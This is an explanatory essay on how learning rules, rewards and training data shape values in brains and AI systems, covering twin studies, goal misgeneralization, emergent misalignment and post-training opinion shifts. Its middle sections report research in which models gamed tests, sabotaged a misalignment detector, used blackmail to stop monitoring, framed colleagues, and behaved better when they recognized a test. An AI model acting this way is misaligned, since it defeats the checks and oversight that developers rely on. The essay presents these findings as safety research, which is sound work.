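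Upbringing may also affect values in ways that choices in a game don't show. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes in separating meat from dairy, but when she plans lunch, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy. Someone else might ask whether to have something spicy, and would end up with a different meal. Aronowitz argues that part of what Masha values survives in how she divides up her options. In TD terms, two people with the same rewards could still differ in which states and actions they distinguish, and so in what they can learn to value.

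### What twin studies measure

Differences between people in the same society are another matter, and genes explain a substantial share of them. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in some value, researchers usually attribute the difference to genes. In the simplest calculation,

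heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

If the correlation is 0.50 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins, heritability is 0.50, so genetic differences account for half of the variation. The calculation assumes that both kinds of twins have equally similar environments and that the effects of genes add together.

Niels Waller and colleagues (1990) compared twins raised together with twins raised apart on five measures of religious interests, attitudes and values. Genes accounted for about half of the variation. John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing (2005) found a similar share for overall political conservatism, but a much smaller one for party identification. Party allegiance may be more like support for a football club, which depends a great deal on the parents one grows up with.

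Such figures are typical of human traits. Tinca Polderman and colleagues (2015) combined twin studies of 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 49 percent. Most of these traits weren't values, but with an average that high, it isn't surprising that values are heritable too.

### Miller's objection to shard theory

In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used findings like these to criticize shard theory, the view that people build their values from crude innate rewards. Miller called it a relatively "blank slate" theory, meaning that it leaves too little to genes. He argued that if people started with the same few rewards and learned the rest, genes should matter less as experience accumulates. But the heritability of many traits rises with age. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 percent in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood, and that of helpful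 behavior rises between the ages of two and seven.

Miller also rejected Turner's argument that the genome can't specify a fear of death because it can't locate the concept of death in the brain. Genes build hearts and spines without access to a finished one, so by the same reasoning they could build a fear of death. Turner replied that evolution can favor people who avoid dying. He claimed only that genes can't directly wire a circuit that responds to the thought of death. If so, genes must influence the fear indirectly, which is compatible with high heritability.

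Byrnes, whose ideas shard theory draws on, accepts the twin studies' findings and thinks his own theory predicts them. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he argues that people inherit different reward functions and keep learning throughout their lives. They try out different friends, jobs and places, and settle into whatever suits their rewards. Suppose Alice's innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but she doesn't encounter such ideas until adulthood. Her leaning will have no visible effect before then. Heritability should therefore rise with age, as Miller says it does.

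The same argument explains why parents have less influence than one might expect. Parents can praise obedience a few times a day, but the child may not find the praise rewarding, and parents can't see what the child is thinking. If a child finds defiant thoughts rewarding, the reward comes with every such thought, perhaps 3,000 times a day in Byrnes's illustration.

This shows that learned values can be heritable, but Byrnes admits that nobody knows what kind of innate reward would make a person sympathetic to authoritarianism or fond of defiance. His view that adults keep learning also seems to conflict with the evidence Rigoli cites that people mostly form their ethical values by adolescence and then keep them. Byrnes points to the large swing in American opinion on gay marriage, which happened too fast for genetic change to explain. Both views could be partly right if people tend to keep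 their broad priorities but change their minds about particular issues.

### Why heritable doesn't mean innate

Knowing what heritability measures makes the dispute easier to resolve. In *Rethinking heritability*, Gamma and Liebrenz distinguish its technical meaning, the share of variation in a population due to genetic differences, from the ordinary biological idea of inheritance. A trait can be thoroughly innate and have almost no heritability. For example, humans have two feet because of their genes, but nearly everyone with fewer than two feet lost a foot through an accident or illness, so genetic differences explain very little of the variation in how many feet people have.

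The reverse is also possible. Imagine that a child's devotion to the local football club equals their innate liking for crowds multiplied by the number of matches they attend:

| | Innate liking for crowds | Matches attended | Devotion to the club | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | Varies from 1 to 3 | 10 for every child | 10 to 30 | 100 percent |
| Town B | 2 for every child | Varies from 0 to 20 | 0 to 40 | 0 percent |

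Devotion develops the same way in both towns, from an innate liking combined with experience. Heritability is 100 percent in Town A only because every child there attends the same number of matches. No child in either town is born attached to the club, and if the families in Town A moved away, their children would probably support a different one.

In real cases, the effects of genes and experience are harder to separate, because genes also influence which experiences people have. A child who likes crowds may ask to go to more matches, and twin studies will usually count the effect as genetic. One reader of Byrnes's post gave the example of a person who is genetically small and weak and learns to fear aggressive people because they are more dangerous to someone of that size. This fear could be heritable without any gene for fearfulness.

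Twin studies also usually compare people within one society, so they can't explain why societies differ. If everyone in Lamalera learned to make generous offers, that norm would add nothing to the variation among the villagers, however much it affected their behavior. Culture can therefore have a very large effect on a trait even when its heritability is 50 percent.

Miller's evidence counts strongly against the idea that everyone starts with the same rewards, which Pope and Byrnes don't hold, but it doesn't show that genes specify what people value. It is still defensible to say that values come from innate circuitry, in the sense that innate rewards, and perhaps an innate tendency to copy others, start the process and influence where it leads. But no one could work out a person's values from that circuitry alone. They would also need to know what the person had experienced and whom they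 had learned from. Even then, if people are like Parkinson and colleagues' rats, some of their ends may outlast the rewards that first made them attractive.

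## Why can the same learning rule and reward produce different values?

TD learning reliably reaches the right value estimates only for situations the learner keeps returning to. People and AI systems constantly meet new situations, where what they pursue depends on how they generalize from what they learned in training. The feedback from training usually fits several possible aims equally well, so something else must determine which one the learner acquires.

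### Berries and leaves

Suppose a learner gets a reward of 1 whenever it picks a red, round berry and 0 whenever it picks a green, square leaf. It describes each object with four numbers, x, which are 1 for a feature the object has and 0 for a feature it lacks. Its value estimate is a weighted sum of these numbers:

V = w(red)·x(red) + w(round)·x(round) + w(green)·x(green) + w(square)·x(square)

Picking an object ends the episode, so there is no later reward to predict and the TD error is just δ = r − V. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error and to the strength of its feature:

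w ← w + αδx

All the weights start at zero. The leaves never change them, because the learner predicts no reward from a leaf and gets none. The first berry produces an error of 1. If α is 0.05, the weights for red and round both rise to 0.05, which makes the berry worth 0.1. Later berries raise both weights equally toward 0.5, where the error is zero. If the learner then sees a red, square object for the first time, it values the object at 0.5, because red adds 0.5 and square adds 0.

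Another learner follows the same rule and gets the same rewards, but its senses register redness three times as strongly, so x(red) is 3 for anything red. The first berry raises its weight for red to 0.15 and its weight for round to 0.05. The weights keep this 3-to-1 ratio and settle at 0.3 and 0.1, since 3 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 1. This learner values the red, square object at 3 × 0.3 = 0.9.

Earlier experience can have an even larger effect. Suppose a learner codes color and shape equally but already gives roundness a weight of 1, perhaps because it used to eat round nuts. It predicts the berry's reward of 1 from the start, so there is no error and redness never gains weight. This is the blocking effect that Kamin found in rats.

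| Learner | Berry | Leaf | Red, square object | Green, round object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal coding | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Redness three times as strong | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Already values roundness | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three learners predict the rewards for berries and leaves perfectly, so more training on berries and leaves would not change them. But given a choice between the two new objects, the learner that codes redness and roundness equally would have no preference, the one that codes redness more strongly would take the red object, and the one that already valued roundness would take the round one.

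For a learner that starts from zero, one formula gives the value of any new object:

V(new) = (x_new · x_berry) / (x_berry · x_berry)

The dot means multiplying the two objects' numbers for each feature and adding the results. When the learner codes redness strongly, the red, square object gets (3 × 3) / (3 × 3 + 1 × 1) = 0.9. A new object is therefore worth more the more it resembles the berry, and that resemblance depends on how the learner codes the features.

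A designer could remove this ambiguity by including some red, square objects in training. It is harder to know which situations to include when the task is complicated.

### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this can happen in neural networks. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles on the way to a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. Each training level had a new layout, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still crossed the levels skillfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

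The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. The reward function was correct, since it rewarded only the coin. But during training, running to the end earned exactly as much reward as looking for the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, and the agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels. The baseline for reaching it by accident was 55.50 percent, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

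Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it in the test, and more randomness helped further. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of a level learned to find it anywhere. Varying the reward's position was less effective in a maze where agents had to reach cheese in the top right corner. When the researchers scattered the cheese over a larger area around the corner, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until that area was quite large.

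*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward can leave an agent with the wrong goal if the exceptions are rare enough. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level out of 1,000, and an agent that always runs to the end misses half of those coins. It loses only 0.05 percent of the possible reward, so training puts very little pressure on it to change. The paper proposes training to reduce the agent's largest shortfall instead, so that failures on rare levels still matter. The theorem shows that the wrong goal can survive training, not that it must, and Langosco and colleagues' 2 percent result shows that an agent may still learn from uncommon exceptions.

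### Color, shape and luck

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89 percent of the time, which looks like a preference for color over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents and found a more complicated explanation. One problem was that the original software shrank each picture before the network received it, which made lines vanish about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. After they corrected this in a simpler maze, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem.

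The network receives a picture as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either. Agents that relied on the green grid would also be drawn to a green line, unlike agents that relied on the red one. The agents differed only in their random seed, which set each network's starting weights and training mazes. Of 512 agents that learned to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

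Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for regularities in what such agents come to value. They trained 298 agents to reach objects with a particular color and shape, many on one object first and then another. Each agent then chose between the objects in 276 pairs, 100 times per pair. The choices were surprisingly orderly. When the researchers scored each object for each agent they analyzed, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90 percent of the pairs not used for scoring.

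In these agents, shape usually mattered more than color, so the earlier preference for color did not hold for all neural networks. Features an agent learned to value in the first stage of training often kept their value after the second stage, even if the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new goal's other feature, much like the learner in the table that already valued roundness.

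Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences using a model with the same basic form as the berry formula. It includes estimates of how strongly the network registers each feature and how readily it confuses one with another. After fitting the model to agents trained in one stage, they could predict the preferences of agents trained in two. The order of the stages sometimes changed an agent's preferences considerably, but a version of the model that ignored order did nearly as well overall. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, so a difference between any two agents may partly reflect luck.

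### Insecure code and its purpose

A language model starts post-training knowing a great deal about people and what their behavior implies about them. This knowledge can change what it learns from an example.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples in which users asked for code and always got code with security flaws. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Nature Asia reports that the trained version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers favored AI enslaving humanity, and others gave violent advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

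*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control experiments from the original study. In one, the model learned from secure answers to the same requests. In the other, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that someone who secretly gives users flawed code is probably malicious, while someone who gives a teacher flawed examples on request is probably being helpful.

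The models in these experiments learned by imitating answers, so the results don't directly concern reward. The two sets of requests also differed, whereas the berry learners received identical inputs. Still, the comparison shows that nobody could have predicted the wider effects from the answers alone.

Dubiński and colleagues repeated the teaching control by training GPT-4.1 on the same data, and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. But when they reworded the questions to resemble the training requests, by mentioning class materials and a legitimate purpose, 7.1 percent of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording, and so did GPT-4o, at 0.3 percent. The harmless explanation seems to have limited where GPT-4.1 behaved badly without completely preventing it from learning the bad behavior.

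### Giving permission to cheat

Reinforcement learning can have similar side effects. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by making a program exit before the tests can fail it. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, studied what else a model learns when its training rewards such tricks. According to *Some Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), Anthropic told models about certain tricks, either in a prompt or through specially written documents, and then trained them on coding tasks where the tricks worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests. When researchers asked one model to help with code for the safety study itself, it wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models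 more likely to sabotage and lie*.

Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, greatly reduced this wider misbehavior. The model still learned to cheat, and the same tricks still earned the reward, but cheating no longer meant defying the people who had set the task. Prompts that strictly forbade cheating increased the wider misbehavior, since the model learned to cheat anyway.

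Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a correct solution would fail and the model had to cheat to pass. To measure misalignment, they averaged ten scores. Eight came from an automated auditor that tested the model in a variety of scenarios. The other two measured how often the model used blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and how often it framed a colleague for breaking the law.

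Across five training runs, models that learned to cheat without an inoculation prompt had average scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that learned to cheat with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the same idea before reinforcement learning began. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The model seemed convinced, since it spoke more favorably of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and rated its own cheating more highly. But after it learned to cheat, its scores over four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, all higher than any score from the models that had never read the documents.

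The documents had already made the model more likely to interfere with monitoring before it learned to cheat. That explains only part of the difference, because the difference remained when Jose and Stastny left out the monitoring test (p = 0.016).

They suspect that the model had already learned from its original training text to associate cheating with bad character, and that the new documents were too few to break the association. To check whether documents could create a new association, they wrote another 19,000 that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, a model trained on these documents gave many more answers that relied on consequences. Learning to cheat without these documents did not have this effect.

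This supports their explanation, but they tested only one association of each kind, in one model. A much larger set of documents might have worked. Timing may also matter, because an inoculation prompt is in the model's context whenever the model is rewarded for cheating. If reward mainly strengthens active thoughts, as shard theory holds, a belief that the model has but isn't using might have little influence, though the experiment didn't test this.

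Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, found that a description of the feedback can change what a model learns from it. They rewarded a small model for agreeing with users about simple sums, even when the users were wrong. In one condition, each prompt contained a label for how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the final test labelled the evaluator as strict, this model accepted 21.6 percent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained without labels. Training with random labels brought no improvement. However, the result was unreliable, as the labels had little effect in three of the nine training runs that differed only in random seed.

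### Why some cheaters stay honest elsewhere

Other teams have had trouble reproducing the wider misalignment. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models. Most learned to cheat consistently, but only some misbehaved more broadly. One version of the small model Olmo 7B framed a colleague 65 percent of the time in one test, but its misalignment rates on the other tests were 5.5 percent or less. Inoculation prompts had no clear benefit. In a comparison of six prompts, the highest rates of framing a colleague and disrupting monitoring occurred with inoculation prompts.

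*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) found even less misalignment in two larger models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b. GPT-OSS-120b learned to cheat by replacing the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success. Yet neither model became noticeably more misaligned on the wider tests. Even when Yudelson and Ivanov told the models during training that cheating was a clear sign of a broken, misaligned model, both kept cheating without becoming worse in other ways.

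Both models did become misaligned when the researchers trained them on insecure code, so they were capable of it. Yudelson and Ivanov think the variety of their coding tasks may have taught the models a collection of separate tricks. Someone who learns only a few tricks that always work might more easily come to think of themselves as a cheat. The researchers also say they may not have trained the models for long enough. A commenter on their post reports that several unpublished attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reward hacking failed, so the published studies may make this result look more common than it is.

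Together, these experiments are strong evidence that rewarding the same behavior can teach different lessons, but weaker evidence about which lesson a particular model will learn. The lesson seems to depend on the model's earlier training, the variety of tasks and the prompt, and nobody has yet separated these influences well.

### Values or only behavior?

Most of these tests measure what an agent does, but several aims can lead to the same action. Langosco and colleagues use the term "behavioral objective" for the reward function an agent appears to pursue. In CoinRun, the objective could have been moving right or reaching the wall at the end. To find out which, they made the wall passable. The agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it got that far.

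The agent moved as if it wanted to go right, but its value estimates, which came from a separate part of the network, were highest just before the wall. The coin made no noticeable difference to these estimates. The reward had been for neither moving right nor reaching the wall. A researcher who read the agent's values directly from its value estimates would have misjudged what it was going to do.

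Language models raise a different problem, because their behavior can depend heavily on how a prompt is worded. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent ordinary helpful answers. On the standard questions, at most 0.4 percent of its answers were misaligned. When they asked it to write its answers inside Python code, the figure rose to 25 percent.

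Inoculation can leave a similar weakness. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained small models on harmful advice while a prompt described them as malicious assistants. Afterward, 1.2 percent of their answers were misaligned without that prompt, compared with 48.1 percent with it. Dubiński and colleagues also got misaligned answers from inoculated models with harmless prompts, including one that told the model to seek the truth, but the same prompts had no such effect on the original model. This suggests that following an instruction to be malicious may not be the whole explanation.

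Kwon and colleagues found that prompts were most likely to bring back the bad behavior when they put the model into an internal state similar to its state during training. In the smaller model they tested, this similarity had a correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity in the meaning of the prompts. These correlations don't establish that the internal state caused the behavior.

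*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence of a cause. The OpenAI researchers compared models' internal activity before and after harmful training and identified a pattern they call a "toxic persona" feature. It controlled misaligned behavior more strongly than any other feature they found, and they could use it to predict which models would misbehave. The training had therefore changed something inside the model that affected its answers on many subjects. But a few hundred harmless training examples restored good behavior, and a model could also play a villain without pursuing a villain's goals.

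Whether such a model has bad values depends partly on how consistently a value has to guide behavior. If it has to do so in nearly every situation, a model that gives hostile answers only when it writes Python doesn't have hostile values. Shard theory allows values to depend on context, so by its standard the same model might have them. On either view, good answers to the usual questions are not enough to show that a model will behave well elsewhere.

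Models may also behave differently because they recognize a test. Golechha and colleagues added different sentences to the prompt of a model that had learned to cheat. Telling it that it was being tested reduced misbehavior more than telling it to behave well. The samples were small and the researchers are not confident in the effect, but if it is real, the usual tests could make a model look better behaved than it is.

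Better evidence of values would come from an agent that kept pursuing the same end in unfamiliar situations, by new means and even when it had to give something up. Brown and Young's maze agents come closest, since they had consistent preferences among objects that had never brought them any reward. Most of the language-model experiments measured how often models gave bad answers or took bad actions, which helps in judging safety but is weaker evidence of what, if anything, the models were trying to achieve.

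## Does the choice of learning rule also shape values?

TD learning works with any reward function, but the details of the learning rule can affect what a learner prefers even when the rewards are fixed. If these effects are large enough, we could infer something about the values of a brain and an AI system from the fact that they share a rule. This is the best objection to the view that the match concerns only how they learn.

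### Waiting for a larger reward

Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 in five steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 2 × 0.9⁵ = 1.18, so the agent waits. With a discount factor of 0.8, it is worth 2 × 0.8⁵ = 0.66, so the agent takes the smaller reward. The preference switches at a discount factor of about 0.87, although the rewards and the environment stay the same.

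Discounting can make a harmful option attractive. Suppose a reward of 1 leads to a penalty of 2 five steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the sequence is worth 1 − 1.18 = −0.18, so the agent avoids it. Lowering the factor to 0.8 raises the value to 1 − 0.66 = 0.34, so the agent seeks it out.

Two systems can both use TD learning and have different discount factors, so we can't infer from the shared rule how patient an AI system will be. This holds whether we count the discount factor as part of the agent's goal, since it determines which sum of rewards the agent learns to predict, or as part of the learning rule, since it appears in the TD error and so affects every update.

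Engineers can use the discount factor to influence what an AI learns. *MONA* (2025) proposes training agents with a discount factor of 0, so that each action counts only for its immediate reward. Training then doesn't reinforce an innocent-looking step just because it makes cheating possible later. To keep the agent useful for long tasks, *MONA* moves the foresight from the learning rule to the reward function. The reward for each step includes an overseer's judgment of how much that step will help in the long run.

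### Good and bad surprises

A learning rule can also affect how an agent treats risk. Suppose an action brings a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Ordinary TD learning settles at the average, 0.5, if the learning rate shrinks. Now give the learner one learning rate for positive errors, α₊, and another for negative errors, α₋. Its estimate stops drifting when the average push upward equals the average push downward:

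½α₊(1 − V) = ½α₋V

V = α₊ / (α₊ + α₋)

If the learner updates three times as strongly on bad surprises as on good ones, V settles at 0.25. With the opposite weighting, V settles at 0.75. Offered a guaranteed reward of 0.4 instead of the gamble, the pessimistic learner would take it and the optimistic one would gamble.

Mihatsch and Neuneier developed this version of TD learning in 2002. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to describe how individuals differ in the weight they give to outcomes that are better or worse than expected.

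Economists had reached a similar idea by another route. In 1991 Gul proposed that people judge the result of a risky choice against what they expected from it, and that disappointment may count for more than a pleasant surprise of the same size. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, prove that the two ideas lead to the same number. A learner with unequal learning rates settles on the value v at which

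average excess over v = (1 + β) × average shortfall below v

Here 1 + β is α₋/α₊, and statisticians call v an expectile. The pessimistic learner above has β = 2 and the optimistic one has β = −2/3. The proof covers a single random reward that the learner receives repeatedly, with learning rates that shrink at a suitable speed. It doesn't cover long sequences of states.

Bellini and colleagues illustrate the difference with a choice of exercise. Running is tolerable even in a busy week, while rock climbing is exhilarating in a quiet week and frustrating in a busy one. If climbing is worth 1 or −1 with equal probability, the pessimistic learner values it at −0.5 and the optimistic learner at 0.5. Someone who saw only that the pessimistic learner avoids climbing might wrongly conclude that it dislikes the activity itself.

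Some evidence suggests that human learning varies in this way. Bellini and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Michael Frank and colleagues, in which people with Parkinson's disease learned more from bad outcomes when off their dopamine-boosting medication and more from good outcomes when on it. If the medication left the rewards unchanged, it altered only the learning rule. *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* (2025) discusses a proposal by Bennett and Niv that depression reduces learning from positive errors. A depressed person could then expect little from uncertain activities even if they still enjoyed good outcomes as much as before.

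The bias also varies within a single brain. The research on distributional TD learning found that individual dopamine cells differ in their optimism. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons* reports that signals resembling TD errors have a positive or negative bias depending on which part of the striatum they reach. Optimistic and pessimistic signals could cancel out, or one kind could dominate a decision, so we can't predict whether an animal will be cautious or bold just from knowing that its dopamine signals resemble TD errors.

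### Different updates, different generalization

A neural network's learning rule includes an optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into changes in the network's weights. The choice of optimizer can affect how a learner generalizes. For example, the berry learner whose senses register redness three times as strongly as roundness used the simple update rule. It valued a new red, square object at 0.9 and a green, round one at 0.1.

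Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides the change to each weight by the typical size of the error signal that weight has been receiving. The signal for redness is always three times as large as that for roundness, so after this division both weights grow equally. They stop at 0.25, where 3 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 1. The red, square object is now worth 0.75 and the green, round one 0.25. The learner has the same senses, experience and rewards, and it still predicts every berry and leaf correctly.

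*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that such effects are common in neural networks, and that engineers should choose optimizers partly for the kind of solution they produce. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that in financial forecasting, models trained with different optimizers learned different functions even when their test errors were statistically indistinguishable. Neither paper is about values, but an agent's goals in new situations depend on how it generalizes.

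### Three algorithms, the same preferences

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can give identical data to different algorithms. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions of two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models during post-training, using 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer's stance on the topic was supportive, opposed or neutral.

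The first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Some models were trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and others on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by an older language model. On immigration, training Llama-3-3B on WildChat raised its average probability of giving a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca raised that probability by 0.01 and the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

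The examples leaned the same way. Of those relevant to the topics, 72.3 percent were neutral in WildChat and 67 percent were supportive in Alpaca. Both datasets were made mainly for training or studying helpful assistants, so the opinions in them were a side effect. But 62 percent of a sample of WildChat's neutral examples were refusals, so the models may have learned to avoid certain questions more than to hold moderate views.

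After SFT, developers often use preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of answers labeled as preferred and rejected. Bhatia and colleagues compared three algorithms:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) first trains a separate reward model to predict the preferences. It then rewards the language model's own answers, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model.
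- Simple preference optimization (SimPO) also removes the frozen copy, and it pushes much less once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin.

Training on standard preference data changed models' opinions little. On UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, the largest shift across three topics was a rise of 0.27 in support for climate action under SimPO. In most pairs in such datasets, the two answers differ in style or length but take much the same position, so models learn little about opinions from them.

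Bhatia and colleagues therefore created pairs for 9,453 prompts in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. They could then reverse the lesson by swapping the labels. These are the changes in the probability of the preferred position for Llama-3-3B, starting from the WildChat version:

| Preferred position | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support immigration | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
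| Oppose immigration | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Support abortion | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Oppose abortion | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |

DPO moved the model a long way toward whichever side the labels favored. SimPO moved it only toward support, and PPO hardly moved it at all. Some of the difference may come from the training settings rather than the algorithms, because Bhatia and colleagues followed the recommended settings for each, and DPO's learning rate was 20 times as high as that of the other two. PPO also changed opinions more when they weakened its penalty.

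*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) explains how such a penalty can preserve a model's old opinions. In a simple case, the probability of an answer after training is proportional to its probability before training times the share of people who prefer it. Suppose a model gives answer A 90 percent of the time and answer B 10 percent of the time, but 60 percent of people prefer B. The products are 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for A and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for B, so the trained model still gives A about 86 percent of the time. Without the penalty, it could get the most reward by always giving B.

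The starting model can also change which algorithm has the larger effect. After Llama-3-3B was trained on Alpaca, PPO raised its opposition to immigration by 0.37 and DPO by 0.26. However, Bhatia and colleagues report the same changes for Qwen-3-4B, so one set of figures is probably a copying error.

### Eleven mixtures of opinion

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the data in smaller steps. They chose survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States answered in opposite ways. They made eleven training sets, raising the share of Democratic answers from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, and did the same for pairs of educational and religious groups. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B.

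Liu and colleagues measured a model's leaning by taking the answers that matched either group's majority and calculating the share that matched one particular group. A score of 0.5 means the model's answers matched both groups equally often. After SFT on the eleven political mixtures, Llama's score for agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. Changing only the data could therefore produce almost any score on the questions the training covered.

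Each model then followed one of five training paths. Some included DPO, and some included group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model produces several answers to the same question and learns from how each one's reward compares with the group's average. All five paths usually amplified the mixture. For example, a model trained on 70 percent Democratic answers might agree with Democrats 85 percent of the time, an amplification of 15 points. The maximum possible amplification, averaged over the unbalanced mixtures Liu and colleagues used for this measure, is 25 points.

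| Training path | Average amplification, in points | Starting models, out of 11, that never returned to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | None |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 | At most 2 in each family |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 | At most 2 in each family |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | 4 Llama, 5 Qwen, 8 OLMo |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | 3 Llama, 7 Qwen, 0 OLMo |

The amplification figures are averages over all three models and all three pairs of groups. They partly reflect the scoring method, which counts only a model's most likely answer. A model that gave the Democratic answer a 70 percent probability on every question would score 100 percent. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification fell on every path, most of all for SFT, but it didn't disappear. They warn that the order of the paths can depend on the scoring method. On questions the training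 had not covered, models still leaned toward the majority in the data, but usually less than the data itself did.

### Undoing an earlier preference

The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment with the political questions. Liu and colleagues started with models that already favored one party to different degrees, then tried all eleven mixtures in the final stage of training. With a second round of SFT, a nearly balanced mixture could bring every model back to agreeing equally with both parties. With DPO, balanced data left models close to their original preference, and strongly partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing answers. Training paths that combined DPO and GRPO often failed to reach equal agreement with any final mixture.

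A plausible explanation for GRPO's failures is that the model rarely produced the answer being rewarded. In this experiment, GRPO generated eight answers to each question and compared their rewards. If a model gives the Republican answer 99 percent of the time, all eight answers will be Republican in about 92 percent of cases (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92). When the reward is for the Democratic answer, all eight get zero, so none is better than average and the model learns nothing. DPO avoids this problem because the training data supplies both answers.

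Training settings may again explain part of the difference. SFT used a learning rate 40 times that of DPO and GRPO, which may have made old preferences easier to overwrite. The three-stage paths also trained on the original mixture twice before the final stage, so their models had more training on the old opinions. Comparing one stage of DPO with one stage of GRPO is cleaner because both used the same learning rate and followed the same SFT.

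A model can keep an old preference even when the usual score no longer shows it. Liu and colleagues further trained some Llama models on 40 examples of the opposing group's opinions. After three training stages, models that had switched from Republican to Democratic changed 83 percent of their Democratic answers to Republican ones, compared with 28 percent for models that had been Democratic from the start. After two stages, the figures were 37 and 26 percent.

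### Direction and strength

These results suggest that data determines the direction of a model's values (which side it favors), and the algorithm determines how strongly the model favors that side and how long the preference lasts. This division doesn't hold in every case, but much of the evidence fits it. Swapping the labels reversed DPO's effect on the model's views on immigration and abortion, and changing the data mixture moved Llama from one end of the political scale to the other.

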